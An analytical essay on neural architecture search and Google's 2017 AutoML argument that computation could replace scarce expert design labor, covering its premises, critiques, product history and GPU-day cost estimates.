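# Replacing expert design labor with computation as the case for neural architecture search

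## What Google's researchers proposed in 2017

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. Before training begins, someone must decide how many layers there will be, what operation each performs and which layers feed which others. These decisions make up the network's architecture, and until the mid-2010s specialists made nearly all of them by hand.

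Neural architecture search (NAS) uses a program to design neural networks. The program generates architectures, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to generate better ones. A search may train thousands of networks to keep one, so it takes a great deal of computation. In 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued publicly that this was worthwhile, as did Jeff Dean, who headed the research group Google Brain, and two of the group's researchers. They reasoned that few people could design networks well, that Google had plenty of computation, and that computation could perhaps replace scarce expertise.

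Google's researchers proposed using computation to replace design labor, the skilled work of choosing and tuning an architecture. Architecture search does not replace the work of collecting the data, deciding what the model should predict, or deploying the finished model.

### How a search takes over the designer's work

Jeff Dean described the expert as someone who sits down and decides that a model will have, for instance, 17 layers, with 3 × 3 convolutions in the first (Hart, 2018, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*). (A 3 × 3 convolution slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights, called a filter, across an image so that the layer detects the same pattern wherever it occurs.) The expert makes many design choices like these from prior knowledge and from what has worked on similar problems, then trains the network, looks at the result, changes something and trains again. Quoc Le, a researcher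 at Google Brain, said in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), "We do it by intuition." The process is also slow. For example, GoogleNet, one of Google's image-recognition networks, took many years of experiment and refinement (Le and Zoph, 2017, *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*).

Designing network architectures by hand was itself a fairly new craft. Zoph and Le (2016) point out in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* that experts in image recognition used to design features by hand, writing rules for summarizing what is in a picture. Deep networks automated that work by learning their own features, and experts had moved on to designing the networks before Google's researchers proposed automating that too.

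People still have to define the search space, the set of architectures that the program may propose, before a search can run. For their experiment on images, Zoph and Le let the program choose, for every layer, a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same four values, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. It could also choose which earlier layers to connect to the current one. The filter choices alone give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possibilities per layer, hence 64⁶, or about 69 billion, different six-layer networks, too many to try by hand or by machine.

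The program has to propose architectures selectively, so this experiment used a controller, a small neural network that writes out a description of an architecture one choice at a time. The system then builds the network described, called the child network, and trains it like any other, here with 50 passes over 45,000 small color pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in which every picture belongs to one of ten classes such as horses, planes or cars. The child's score is its accuracy on 5,000 further pictures not used in training. Finally, the system adjusts the controller so that choices that led to high scores become more likely in the next proposals, and the loop begins again.

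Zoph and Le ran the loop 12,800 times, with 800 child networks in training at any moment. The controller began with six-layer networks and had to make them two layers deeper after every 1,600 samples. The researchers then took the architecture with the best score, tried several training settings, such as different learning rates, trained the best version to completion and only then measured it on the test pictures. A parallel experiment on text used the same loop with a different search space. The controller built a cell, the unit that a language network applies again at each word, from additions, multiplications and a few standard functions. The data came from the Penn Treebank, a body of English text widely used to compare how well models predict the next word.

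The controller is only one way to propose architectures. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) also lists random sampling, evolutionary methods and several others, and dates the subject's entry into mainstream machine learning to Zoph and Le's results.

Researchers usually measure the computation a search uses in GPU-days. A GPU is a graphics processor, a chip whose parallel arithmetic suits neural networks, and a GPU-day is one such chip running for 24 hours. The unit doesn't account for the chip model, so a GPU-day in 2016 involved less arithmetic than one a few years later. According to the survey, Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, or 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days.

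### The argument as its authors put it

Dean made the case early in January 2017 at AI Frontiers, a conference in Santa Clara, California. MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) reported his words a week later. "Currently the way you solve problems is you have expertise and data and computation," he said, then asked, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" He called the field "automated machine learning" and named it among his group's most promising work. The magazine added that companies were paying a premium for experts, who were in short supply.

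On 17 May 2017, at its annual developer conference, Google gave the idea a product-like name, AutoML. (The term also refers to automated machine learning in general, and Google later used it for a range of cloud services.) Announcing it in Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, Pichai first complained that designing neural networks takes a great deal of time and expertise that only a small community has. He hoped AutoML would take "an ability that a few PhDs have today" and, "in three to five years," make it possible for "hundreds of thousands of developers to design new neural nets for their particular needs."

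Pichai was referring to developers in that sentence. He did not promise networks to people who cannot program or say that the PhDs would become unnecessary. He expressed a separate hope for research on the same day, when he wrote to MIT Technology Review that the work "could accelerate the whole field."

In the same post, Google said it would soon rent out Cloud TPUs, its own machine-learning processors, to outside companies. The magazine noted that AutoML fitted well with Google's plan to win corporate customers for its cloud business, which lagged behind Amazon's and Microsoft's. A firm that sells computation has an obvious interest in the idea that computation can replace scarce staff. That interest helps explain why Google's chief executive was announcing a research method whose published results covered two benchmarks, though it is not an argument against the idea.

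Le and Zoph published their own account that day for readers with some technical background. They estimated that a typical ten-layer network has about ten billion possible designs and described the loop of proposing, training, scoring and updating. They reported accuracies "on par with" those of models designed by experts, including some on their own team. They first mentioned non-experts in their last sentence, where they wrote that careful analysis of the machine-made architectures, if successful, could inspire new kinds of network and let non-experts create networks for their own needs.

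The best-known number in the argument, a hundredfold increase in computation, comes from a lecture Dean gave to a group of start-up founders, which Y Combinator's *Jeff Dean’s Lecture for YC AI* (2017) dates to that summer. As transcribed in Ochtarcus' *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, he said that a solution currently takes data, plenty of computation and a human expert who picks the model and its settings. Google wanted to start with data, "maybe use a hundred times as much compute," and do without the expert. A listener later recalled his slide as listing a person, data and compute, and then removing the person.

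Dean did not explain how he arrived at the factor of a hundred, but it is consistent with another comparison in the same lecture. He said a person struggles to keep 50 or 100 experiments in mind, whereas the search could run 12,000 in a weekend (much less time than the survey's three to four weeks). Twelve thousand is 120 times 100, so if each experiment takes about the same amount of computation, replacing a diligent expert's trials with the search's would take roughly a hundred times as much. Dean did not draw this connection himself, and with such round numbers the match may be a coincidence.

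He also told the founders that the swap mattered because perhaps 10 million organizations had data suited to machine learning, while only about a thousand had hired experts. In his 2018 ScaledML talk, he repeated the 10 million figure but compared it with about 10,000 organizations that were using models in real products. The second number was ten times higher than before, partly because he was now counting something different. He gave no source for these numbers in either talk, and they seem to be order-of-magnitude estimates from someone well placed to guess.

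Dean made the broadest version of the argument in 2018, when he asked whether one could, in Hart's transcript, "get the human out of the loop for solving every new problem" in machine learning. He also added a condition that the 2017 statements lack. He said architecture search had shown that a machine can explore a space of designs faster than people can when it has a good reward metric, a number that measures what one really cares about. He wanted to extend the method to computer systems such as databases and operating systems, but he thought that finding the right metric for them and a clean way to plug in the learning was still an open problem.

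Dean raised the exchange as a question in January, described it in the summer as something Google would like, and posed it as a "what if" the following year. He did not say in any of these talks that it already worked in general. He told the founders that the method was only just feasible, and only for small problems.

### Two claims in one argument

These statements combine two predictions that need different evidence. The first is that people without machine learning expertise will get models made for their own problems without an expert's help. The second is that a search will find better architectures than the best experts do.

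Pichai made the access claim in his post, as did Dean when he counted organizations. The 2016 paper is about performance. According to its abstract, the method can design a network that "rivals the best human-invented architecture" on images, and its cell for language beats the standard one. Le made the strongest performance claim when he told MIT Technology Review that "in a sense" the machine had "found something we didn't know about." In their May blog post, he and Zoph reported performance and hoped for access. Dean made both claims, often within a few minutes of each other.

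The performance claim and the access claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a search beats every human design but takes hundreds of processors for weeks. A handful of rich laboratories get better networks, and the dentist's software supplier gets nothing. Now suppose a search runs overnight on one processor but produces networks that a good specialist would find mediocre. Those networks may still be all that a company with no specialist needs.

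The early experiments measured performance, and the results were respectable. On CIFAR-10, the best searched network had a test error of 3.65 percent, slightly better than the previous best model built on a similar scheme. The paper's own table also lists a human design, 190 layers deep, at 3.46 percent, so "rivals" is the right word. On the Penn Treebank, the searched cell was clearly better, with a perplexity of 62.4, or 3.6 below the previous best. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The cell also did well when the researchers used it to predict text character by character, and Dean told the founders that it had beaten the usual design at predicting what comes next in medical records. These transfers matter because a design that only suited its own benchmark would be of little use.

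Dean also supported his case for performance with results beyond architectures. His lecture presented a second search, over update rules, the formulas by which training adjusts a network's weights. The program could combine quantities such as the current gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) and a running average of recent gradients. It found about 15 formulas unlike the familiar ones, and Dean said almost all of them did better than the human designs. An expression that recurred in them in effect speeds training up when the current gradient points the same way as the recent ones and slows it sharply when it doesn't, a rule people can understand and reuse. A third program decided which parts of a network should run on which of several chips, and its layouts were about 20 percent faster than those of human experts. If these results held up, search could improve on several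 kinds of expert judgment, including architecture design.

No comparable experiment tested the access claim. A direct test would have people who cannot design a network use the tool on their own data, then compare the results with what a hired expert would have made. Instead, researchers at one of the strongest machine learning groups in the world ran the tool on CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, two of the field's most familiar benchmarks. Their experiments supported the access claim only indirectly, through the argument that a program that can match experts can surely spare other people the need for one. Even this indirect case depended on future searches needing less computing power, as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal remarked to MIT Technology Review in January 2017.

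In the magazine's January article, Otkrist Gupta, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, expressed a more modest hope than either of these. He had built a similar system with colleagues, and said he started after frustrating hours of designing and testing models himself. He saw the benefit as "easing the burden on the data scientist," who could then spend the time on higher-level ideas. The expert would keep the job but spend fewer hours on the dull part. Of all the hopes for the method, this one comes closest to directly exchanging computation for labor, and it would be fulfilled even if no non-expert used the tool and no searched network set a record.

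### Older versions of the idea

Researchers wanted to replace human tuning with computation well before Google's version of the idea. Early work focused on hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. In the abstract of *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues wrote that humans had done this job because they are efficient when only a few trials are possible. They argued that computer clusters and GPUs now allowed more trials, which let algorithms find better results. Bengio, a co-author, had worked on software that learns to learn as early as the 1990s.

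Bergstra and his colleagues ran experiments that were tiny by the standard of 2017. They worked with deep belief networks, an early type of deep network, of one to three layers. Earlier researchers had tuned these networks by a mix of manual and grid search, with an average of 41 trials per dataset. On several datasets, 32 trials with random settings did as well. On a harder dataset of rotated handwritten digits over background images, random trials leveled off below the result of manual search. Bergstra and his colleagues then took the two hardest datasets and tried methods that used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. These beat both the random trials and the manual results. They concluded that tuning should count as a formal outer loop of learning, and that it should get a larger share of CPU time than researchers were used to giving it. Google's researchers made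 the same argument in 2017 on a larger scale.

Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, had meanwhile taken a similar position on ordinary software. In his December 2010 technical report, *Programming by Optimisation*, he asked programmers to stop settling every design choice early. They should leave alternatives in the code and let an optimizer find the combination that runs fastest on the inputs at hand. In the abstract he described this as "substituting human labour by computation," a phrase he repeated in his 2012 magazine article, *Programming By Optimization*.

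Hoos's main example was SPEAR, a program that solves logic problems that arise in checking software for errors. Its designer, Domagoj Babić, had worked hard to set its parameters by hand. An automatic tuner then found settings that made it more than 500 times faster on the problems of interest. After seeing early results, Babić let the tuner adjust more of his design, including parts he had tried and abandoned, until the program had 26 parameters and about 8 × 10¹⁷ configurations. The tuned version won its category in a 2007 competition. According to the 2012 article, it used components that had looked useless during manual tuning. Le would report much the same kind of surprise in 2017.

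Others brought the approach closer to the networks that Google would search. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2013), in *Making a Science of Model Search*, applied it to vision systems with hundreds of settings. They complained that tuning often relied on personal experience and that researchers had to repeat it when applying an algorithm to a new kind of problem. The access claim was also circulating by then. The program of PyCon Canada (2013), a Python conference, advertised a talk on the tuning software hyperopt, promising accurate models "from data alone, without operator intervention." Hoos had also moved into machine learning. The invited-talk slides *Machine Learning & Optimisation* (Hoos, 2014) presented a system from 2012–13 that picks both the learning algorithm and its settings for a given dataset.

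Zoph and Le described what they saw as the shortcomings of this literature. Most hyperparameter methods search a space of fixed length, so the user must decide in advance how many choices there are to make. In practice, these methods often work better when somebody, usually an expert, supplies a good model to start from. Evolutionary methods, which had been composing whole networks for years, were more flexible, but they were slow or relied on many rules of thumb. Zoph and Le's controller could generate descriptions of any length and started from scratch, and Google had the computing power to train 12,800 of the networks it proposed.

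The larger break with the earlier work is the role it leaves for people. Hoos gave the tedious half of the job to the machine so that people could spend their time inventing new mechanisms for it to choose among, and in his scheme a program's designers end up writing more alternatives than before. Dean's formula includes only data and computation. Yet when a listener at the founders' lecture asked what would become of machine learning experts, Dean's answer came close to Hoos's. He said researchers would keep having new ideas and could add them to the search space, where the program would combine them with simpler building blocks. They would also still have to work out which problems were worth solving.

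## The argument, premise by premise

To get from Dean's formula of data and computation to millions of new users of machine learning, he and Pichai needed at least four premises:

1. Expertise in machine learning is scarce, and the scarcity holds back its use.
2. Designing architectures is a large part of what the experts do.
3. Design is trial and error with a measurable score, so a machine can do it.
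4. Computation is abundant and will get cheaper.

Neither man listed the four premises, but their talks and posts state or imply each one. The performance claim, that a search can beat the best experts, depends only on the last two. The access claim depends on all four. It also assumes, though Google's leaders did not say so, that each new problem needs its own architecture.

### How scarce the experts were

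In November 2017, The New York Times explained the appeal of Google's AutoML by citing some estimates that only 10,000 people worldwide could build the algorithms behind the new AI, according to the passage in CITRIS's *Building A.I. that can build A.I*. The figure came from Element AI, a start-up in Montreal. In an October story on pay, also published by Gulf News as *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, the Times had used it for the number of people able to do serious AI research. That group is much narrower than the group of people able to train a useful model for a company.

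Element AI later explained that it had based the figure only on people active at academic AI conferences, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* The company then counted again using LinkedIn profiles and got larger numbers, and other firms got even larger ones. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) compared several such counts in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* and found that they had no agreed definition of an AI expert.

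| Who counted | Whom they included | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2017 | People active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years | fewer than 10,000 | IndustryWeek |
| Element AI, 2018 | People on LinkedIn with relevant skills and a PhD earned since 2015 | about 22,000 | IndustryWeek |
| Element AI, 2018 | The same, with a PhD from any year | at most 90,000 | IndustryWeek |
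| Tencent, 2017 | AI researchers and industry practitioners | 200,000 to 300,000 | IndustryWeek |
| Diffbot | People skilled in machine learning | over 700,000 | Zwetsloot and colleagues |

The highest estimate is 70 times the lowest. Zwetsloot and colleagues think that Tencent and Diffbot included people with only basic skills, and that the right number depends on the kind of work. Element AI also had a reason to prefer a low number, because it sold AI services and customers who believe they can't hire experts are more likely to buy them. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagne, said he wanted to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

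Dean's version of the premise holds up better against these doubts than the famous number does. If his figure of 10 million organizations with suitable data is roughly right, even Diffbot's 700,000 people would provide one person each for only 7 percent of them. His figure of 10,000 organizations using models in products was probably too low, since more than 10,000 businesses were already using Google's cloud AI services in January 2018, according to Google's *Cloud AutoML*. Many of them presumably called ready-made models, which Dean may not have counted. A higher count would narrow the gap between his two figures but not close it.

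The gap shows that most organizations with data did not use machine learning, but not why. Some may have had no useful question their data could answer, or no engineers to put a model to use. Some evidence supports Dean's explanation. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2018 World Economic Forum survey in which firms ranked skill gaps among their top two barriers to adopting technology, though those gaps cover many skills besides machine learning.

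Pay is better evidence of scarcity than these head counts, because employers actually spent the money. The New York Times put typical pay for AI specialists at $300,000 to $500,000 a year or more in salary and stock. Feldman (2017), in *AI Engineers Commanding Six-Figure Salaries*, notes that this range came from nine people who worked for major technology companies or had considered offers from them, so it describes the richest employers. Company filings are firmer evidence. DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, spent $138 million on staff in 2016 as it grew to 400 employees, or $345,000 each. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid one top researcher more than $1.9 million that year. But Zwetsloot and colleagues also give a median of $110,000 for American respondents to a survey by Kaggle, a website where data scientists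 compete and share work. Employers were paying extremely high salaries to people who could advance the field, but ordinary professional salaries to most of the people who might train a model for a retailer.

Training could also ease the shortage. Gagne expected new university programs to need at least three to four years to make a difference, which is close to Pichai's three to five years for AutoML. According to VentureBeat (2019), the number of people on LinkedIn who described themselves as AI professionals rose from 22,000 in 2018 to more than 36,000 a year later. Some of that growth may be people adopting a fashionable job title. Even so, a shortage of experts does not show that automating their work would be quicker than training more people to do it.

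### How much of the work is architecture design

Rachel Thomas of fast.ai, an organization that teaches deep learning to programmers, published a detailed critique of Google's argument in July 2018. She had watched Dean's keynote that March and was surprised that trying out architectures was the only step of machine learning work he singled out, because she could think of more than 30. Before any modeling, someone has to find a part of the business where a prediction would help, learn what data exist, join data from different sources and deal with missing values. Afterwards, someone has to build the model into a product, decide how often to retrain it and watch for changes in the incoming data.

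Her list includes choosing an architecture as one of several settings within one stage. She argued that in most projects this choice is nowhere near the hardest or most time-consuming part. She said that cleaning data and getting a network to train at all are harder and take longer. To illustrate the difficulty of training, she described how the AI researcher Ali Rahimi asked a conference audience how many had built a deep network from scratch, seen it fail and felt bad about themselves. Many raised their hands, and Rahimi said it happened to him about every three months.

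Google's own engineers had made a related point about software. A diagram from one of their papers, reproduced in Fast Forward Labs' *The promise of Automated Machine Learning (AutoML)* (2017), shows machine learning code as a small part of a working system, surrounded by much larger parts for handling data, serving predictions and monitoring. Fast Forward Labs concluded that most companies stood to gain more, in the near term, from tools that make their existing data staff faster. Cloudera, which owned Fast Forward Labs, sold such a tool, and the article advertised it.

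Neither Thomas's list of steps nor the engineers' look at code measures how long each step takes, and a single step on a list can take half the time of a project. If architecture design takes a tenth of the skilled hours, even a perfect search saves at most a tenth of them, but nobody in this exchange had a figure for that fraction.

Google's side could also argue that hours are the wrong measure, because a company that knows its own business can clean its own data but cannot design a network. Design would then be the obstacle even if it took only an afternoon. This is a fair objection to simply counting steps, but it fails if the company can use a good existing architecture, as it usually could by 2018.

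The premise is much closer to the truth in research laboratories. GoogleNet took years to refine, and people like Le and Zoph designed networks for a living. Thomas agreed that search was useful to the small fraction of researchers who do that work. Google's researchers seem to have described their own jobs accurately and then assumed that experts elsewhere did the same work.

### Whether there is a score to aim at

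One of Dean's examples, the program that spreads a network over several chips, meets his condition of a good reward metric almost perfectly. The obvious human solution is to give each chip a block of consecutive layers, but if the blocks involve unequal work, some chips sit idle. In his 2018 talk, as Hart transcribed it, Dean described how the program proposes a placement, runs the network and measures how long one training step takes, which serves as the reward. For networks with 80,000 or 90,000 operations, the program first groups the operations and then places the groups, learning to do both from the same measurement.

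Step time works well because speed is nearly all that anyone wants from a placement. The program can also measure it directly and quickly, without a person having to judge the result.

Wildlife conservation is a harder case. Google's post launching Cloud AutoML quoted the Zoological Society of London, which had millions of pictures from cameras triggered by passing animals and was paying people to label them by species. A search can score a child network on how often it names the right animal, but the society wanted to learn where populations live and how people affect them, and the search has no comparable score for that. Average accuracy can also mislead, because cameras presumably photograph common animals far more often than rare ones, so a network could miss nearly every rare animal and still score well. Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search*, the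 manual for its current search service, advises against using the service on data in which some classes are very rare.

Architecture design falls between these cases. Accuracy on held-out pictures is easy to compute and clearly worth having, but it doesn't measure other things that engineers want. Thomas gave the example of AmoebaNet, a network that Google found by evolutionary search. It was accurate and efficient to train on one machine, but the search had not rewarded networks for training well across many machines, and AmoebaNet did this worse than ResNet, a standard network designed by people.

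Researchers can fix such gaps by changing the score. For MnasNet, a network for phones, Google's researchers rewarded speed as well as accuracy. According to Google Cloud, the result ran 2.3 times faster than NASNet, an earlier searched network, and was 1.2 percent more accurate. It also beat MobileNetV2, another network designed for phones, in both speed and accuracy. These results support Dean's premise that a machine can do much of the trial and error, provided people can first write down what they want as a number. Someone still has to notice that phones need speed and decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

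### Who had the computation

In January 2017, Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that automated design was finally working because of more powerful computers and deep learning. He also thought it required such extreme computing power that it was not yet a practical way to lighten experts' work or partly replace them. Otkrist Gupta of MIT believed this would change, and he and his colleagues planned to release their search software for anyone to use.

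Gupta was right that the search would come to need less computation. Early in 2018, Dean co-wrote a paper on a method that needed roughly a thousandth of the computation of the original. But Bengio doubted the method as it stood, and an organization that couldn't afford one expert was unlikely to have 800 spare graphics processors. In 2017, computation was "abundant" only at Google and a few companies like it.

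Those who lacked the computing power for neural architecture search could rent it from Google. Thomas made this conflict of interest one of her main criticisms, noting that computing power was Google's clear advantage over everyone else, though she did not think the conflict made the company's claims false. Some months earlier, Fast Forward Labs had called AutoML, with some admiration, an "excellent strategy to monetize Google's cloud compute offering."

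Thomas thought it odd that Dean, a month after his paper on search with far less computation, gave a keynote again proposing a hundredfold increase in computation. Dean may just have been using an old round number to illustrate a general idea. The paper counts against the charge that Google's research simply served its sales, because a company intent on selling processor time gains little by publishing a method that uses a thousandth as much. Commercial interests were also common on all sides of this debate, as Element AI's count of experts and Cloudera's newsletter show. Google's conflict of interest is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company.

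Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux surveyed authors at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, about how they had run their experiments. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* reports response rates of about 36 percent for NeurIPS and 49 percent for ICLR. The vast majority of respondents with experiments had tuned their hyperparameters. Almost half of these had done it by hand, and most of the rest had used grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values chosen in advance. Only 7 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 6 percent of the ICLR papers used a method more elaborate than manual tuning, grid search or random search.

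The survey's respondents, all authors at the field's leading conferences, typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models. Bergstra and his colleagues set out in 2011 to improve on work that had averaged 41 trials, so practice had barely changed in almost a decade. Varoquaux thinks the high cost of training modern networks is the most likely reason, though habit may have played a part. The survey asked about hyperparameters and not about architectures, but researchers who stop at 50 trials when tuning hyperparameters are in no position to train 12,800 child networks.

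### Reusing a trained network

Thomas proposed solving the shortage of experts with transfer learning, which reuses a network that someone else has already trained. Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of machine parts and wants to separate cracked parts from sound ones. She downloads a network trained on a million everyday pictures. Its layers already respond to corners, circles and other shapes found in nearly all photographs. She replaces the last layer, which sorts pictures into the original categories, with one that has two outputs, cracked and sound. Then she trains the network a little further on her own pictures, a step called fine-tuning. Because most of the weights are already close to what she needs, she needs far less data and computation than she would to train from scratch.

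Someone who downloads trained weights cannot easily combine them with an architecture search of her own, because weights only make sense in the architecture they were trained in. She has to either train a new architecture from scratch or keep the downloaded weights and leave the architecture mostly unchanged.

Thomas thought that transfer learning and architecture search rest on opposite assumptions. Transfer learning works if similar problems can share an architecture, while running a search for every problem makes sense only if each dataset has a specialized architecture that suits it best, and she had seen no evidence for that. She also pointed out that search needs more training examples, which puts the small organizations Google wanted to reach at a disadvantage. Google Cloud now also advises its customers against architecture search when training data are limited.

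As evidence for transfer learning, Thomas cited work by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, who had adapted one pretrained language model to six collections of text and got the best results to date at classifying all six. A year later, she made her case in a keynote at the AutoML researchers' own workshop. In the abstract, *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, Thomas (2019) wrote that fast.ai had helped more than 200,000 people without using any methods from the AutoML literature. That is fast.ai's own count, and it includes people who learned from its courses as well as those who built something, but it is still a large number of non-experts to compare with Pichai's hundreds of thousands.

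Google named both transfer learning and architecture search as technologies behind AutoML Vision, and promised customers a simple model "in minutes." In 2018 nobody could run an architecture search from scratch that quickly, so the speed presumably came from reusing trained networks.

A good reply in defense of search is that an architecture needs to be found only once. Google's researchers found NASNet's building block using the small images of CIFAR-10, then stacked copies of it into a network for ImageNet, a far larger collection. They could publish the result and let everyone fine-tune it. If a search costs C and N organizations use the result, each organization's share is C/N, so a search that no single small company could afford becomes cheap when 10,000 companies share it. Thomas welcomed this use of search and reported that AmoebaNet, with some training tricks from fast.ai, had become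 the cheapest network to train on ImageNet with a single machine.

This reply supports a different argument from the one Pichai made. He wanted developers to design networks "for their particular needs," but here they would all download the same one. Sharing also works just as well for a network that people designed, such as ResNet. If one good design can serve everybody, the world needs only a few designers, and a shortage of designers can't be what keeps millions of organizations from using machine learning. Search may still produce a better network to share, which would support the performance claim, but the small company would get its access from the sharing rather than from the search.

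A separate search can make sense for users whose needs a shared network can't meet, such as running a model on a particular chip with little memory and a strict limit on delay. These users tend to be companies that build hardware or run models on a very large scale, and such companies are more likely than most to employ experts already.

### What became of Pichai's forecast

Pichai's three to five years ended between May 2020 and May 2022. Google started quickly, announcing AutoML Vision in January 2018 and services for translation and language that July (Hu, 2018, *Understanding AutoML and Neural Architecture Search*). AutoML Vision customers uploaded pictures through a drag-and-drop page and received a trained model. Disney used it to label merchandise by character and color so that shoppers could search for it.

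Early demand was weak. In August 2018, when the first of Google's products was only months old, AIwire (2018) reported on a survey by the publisher O'Reilly in which just 3 percent of respondents said they used cloud machine learning services such as AutoML. Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019) found that use of Google Cloud AutoML among data scientists had nearly doubled in a year. But the increase may have started from a very small base, and data scientists were not the people Pichai had said he wanted to reach. It is also doubtful that someone who uploads pictures and receives a model has designed a neural net in Pichai's sense, even if the service ran a search in the background.

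By 2022, developers who wanted their own model for text or pictures commonly downloaded a pretrained network and fine-tuned it, much as Thomas had recommended. Google itself had encouraged this in 2018 by releasing BERT, a language model that others could adapt to a new task by adding a single layer.

Google later closed much of the AutoML line. It shut the original Vision, Tables, Video and Natural Language services in July and August 2024, according to Google Cloud, but this was mostly a migration, since the company told customers to move to Vertex AI, its newer machine learning platform. The closures within Vertex AI are better evidence of how practice had changed, because Google sent both text and video customers to Gemini, its large general-purpose model. From September 2024, customers could no longer train AutoML models to classify text, pick out names or judge sentiment, and the existing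 models stopped working in June 2025. AutoML for video ended the following month. As of July 2026, Google's list of discontinued features gave no closing date for the Vertex AI versions of AutoML for images and tables.

A developer can customize Gemini without training it by writing a prompt that describes the task in ordinary language and perhaps includes a few examples. If that isn't good enough, she can tune the model on examples of her own. Either way, she makes no decisions about architecture. Gemini builds on the Transformer, which Google researchers designed by hand and published in June 2017, a month after Pichai's forecast.

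Pichai was broadly right that developers without doctorates would be able to get models for their own needs, but he was wrong about how. He had imagined many small networks, each designed for its user. Nothing in the history of Google's products suggests that hundreds of thousands of these developers were designing neural networks by 2022. Computation did replace much local expertise, but Google and its competitors used it to train a few very large models that everyone could share.

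Google still offers architecture search as a specialist service. In a July 2026 version of its manual, Google Cloud warns customers not to expect a good result from their data without experimentation. It offers ready-made search spaces for vision tasks, which a novice can try, but most users have to define their own search space and reward. Google Cloud says a customer should have an in-house team for tuning models, with some idea of which parts of an architecture to vary, and several thousand dollars to spend on an experiment. It recommends trying conventional methods first, including hyperparameter tuning, and using architecture search only when they bring no further gain.

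## How many GPU-days replaced how much researcher effort

Dean's formula replaces the expert with a hundred times the computation. If searches took over work that designers used to do, some number of GPU-days must have replaced a year of a designer's time. Google's early papers report how many processors ran and for how long, but not how many hours people spent on the searches or on the human designs that the searches competed with. Any estimate of the rate at which GPU-days replaced designer time in those years therefore relies on guesses about labor.

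### What an exchange rate measures

The exchange rate is the amount of computation that replaces a given amount of researcher effort while the quality of the result stays the same. Suppose a team can reach a certain accuracy by hand, using L₁ researcher-years and C₁ GPU-days, or by search, using L₂ researcher-years and C₂ GPU-days. The average rate is the extra computation divided by the labor saved:

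average rate = (C₂ − C₁) / (L₁ − L₂)

If hand design takes three researcher-years and 1,000 GPU-days, and the search takes one researcher-year and 5,000 GPU-days, the rate is (5,000 − 1,000) / (3 − 1), or 2,000 GPU-days per researcher-year. Both subtracted terms are easy to forget, but people who design networks by hand also have to train them (C₁), and somebody has to set up the search (L₂).

The average rate compares a whole search with a whole human effort. A manager who already has some researchers and some processors needs the marginal rate, which is the number of additional GPU-days that would make up for losing one researcher-day. It can be far from the average. The first few hundred GPU-days might spare a researcher weeks of dull tuning, while the last few hundred improve nothing that anyone would have bothered to work on. (Economists describe how quickly the marginal rate worsens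 with the elasticity of substitution.)

People also use "exchange rate" to mean only a comparison of prices, such as how many GPU-days a researcher's salary would buy. That number can be calculated whether or not computation can do any of the researcher's work, so it is not evidence that one can replace the other.

Where computation can replace researcher effort, their relative prices determine whether the trade is worthwhile. If a researcher-year costs as much as 10,000 GPU-days, a search saves money only if it uses fewer than 10,000 GPU-days for each researcher-year it replaces.

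### What the searches cost

The 2018 survey's range of 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days for Zoph and Le's search corresponds to three to four weeks on 800 GPUs. A footnote in the group's next paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), gives the duration as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. That averages 1.75 GPU-days, or 42 GPU-hours, for each of the 12,800 child networks.

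The search in the 2017 paper, which produced NASNet, ran on 500 GPUs for 4 days, or 2,000 GPU-days, which was 11 times fewer than the earlier search. (An appendix gives 450 GPUs, which would make it 1,800.) It also covered more child networks, 20,000 in all, at about 2.4 hours each. Zoph and colleagues saved time by having the controller design only two small blocks of layers, called cells, and building each child from a few copies of them. They also trained each child for 20 passes over the data instead of 50. Part of the saving came from hardware, since they used Nvidia P100s and the earlier search had used slower K40s. The researchers estimated that the new procedure was about seven times as efficient.

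*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) searched nearly the same space without a controller. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate with one small random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest network in the population. One search trained 20,000 networks on 450 K40 GPUs in about 7 days, or 3,150 GPU-days, and yielded AmoebaNet.

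Published figures for search compute sometimes label GPU-days as GPU-hours. The NASNet footnote correctly multiplies 800 GPUs by 28 days and 500 GPUs by 4 days, but calls the products GPU-hours, which understates the compute for both searches by a factor of 24. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) has the same mistake for AmoebaNet, with 3,150 "GPU hours."

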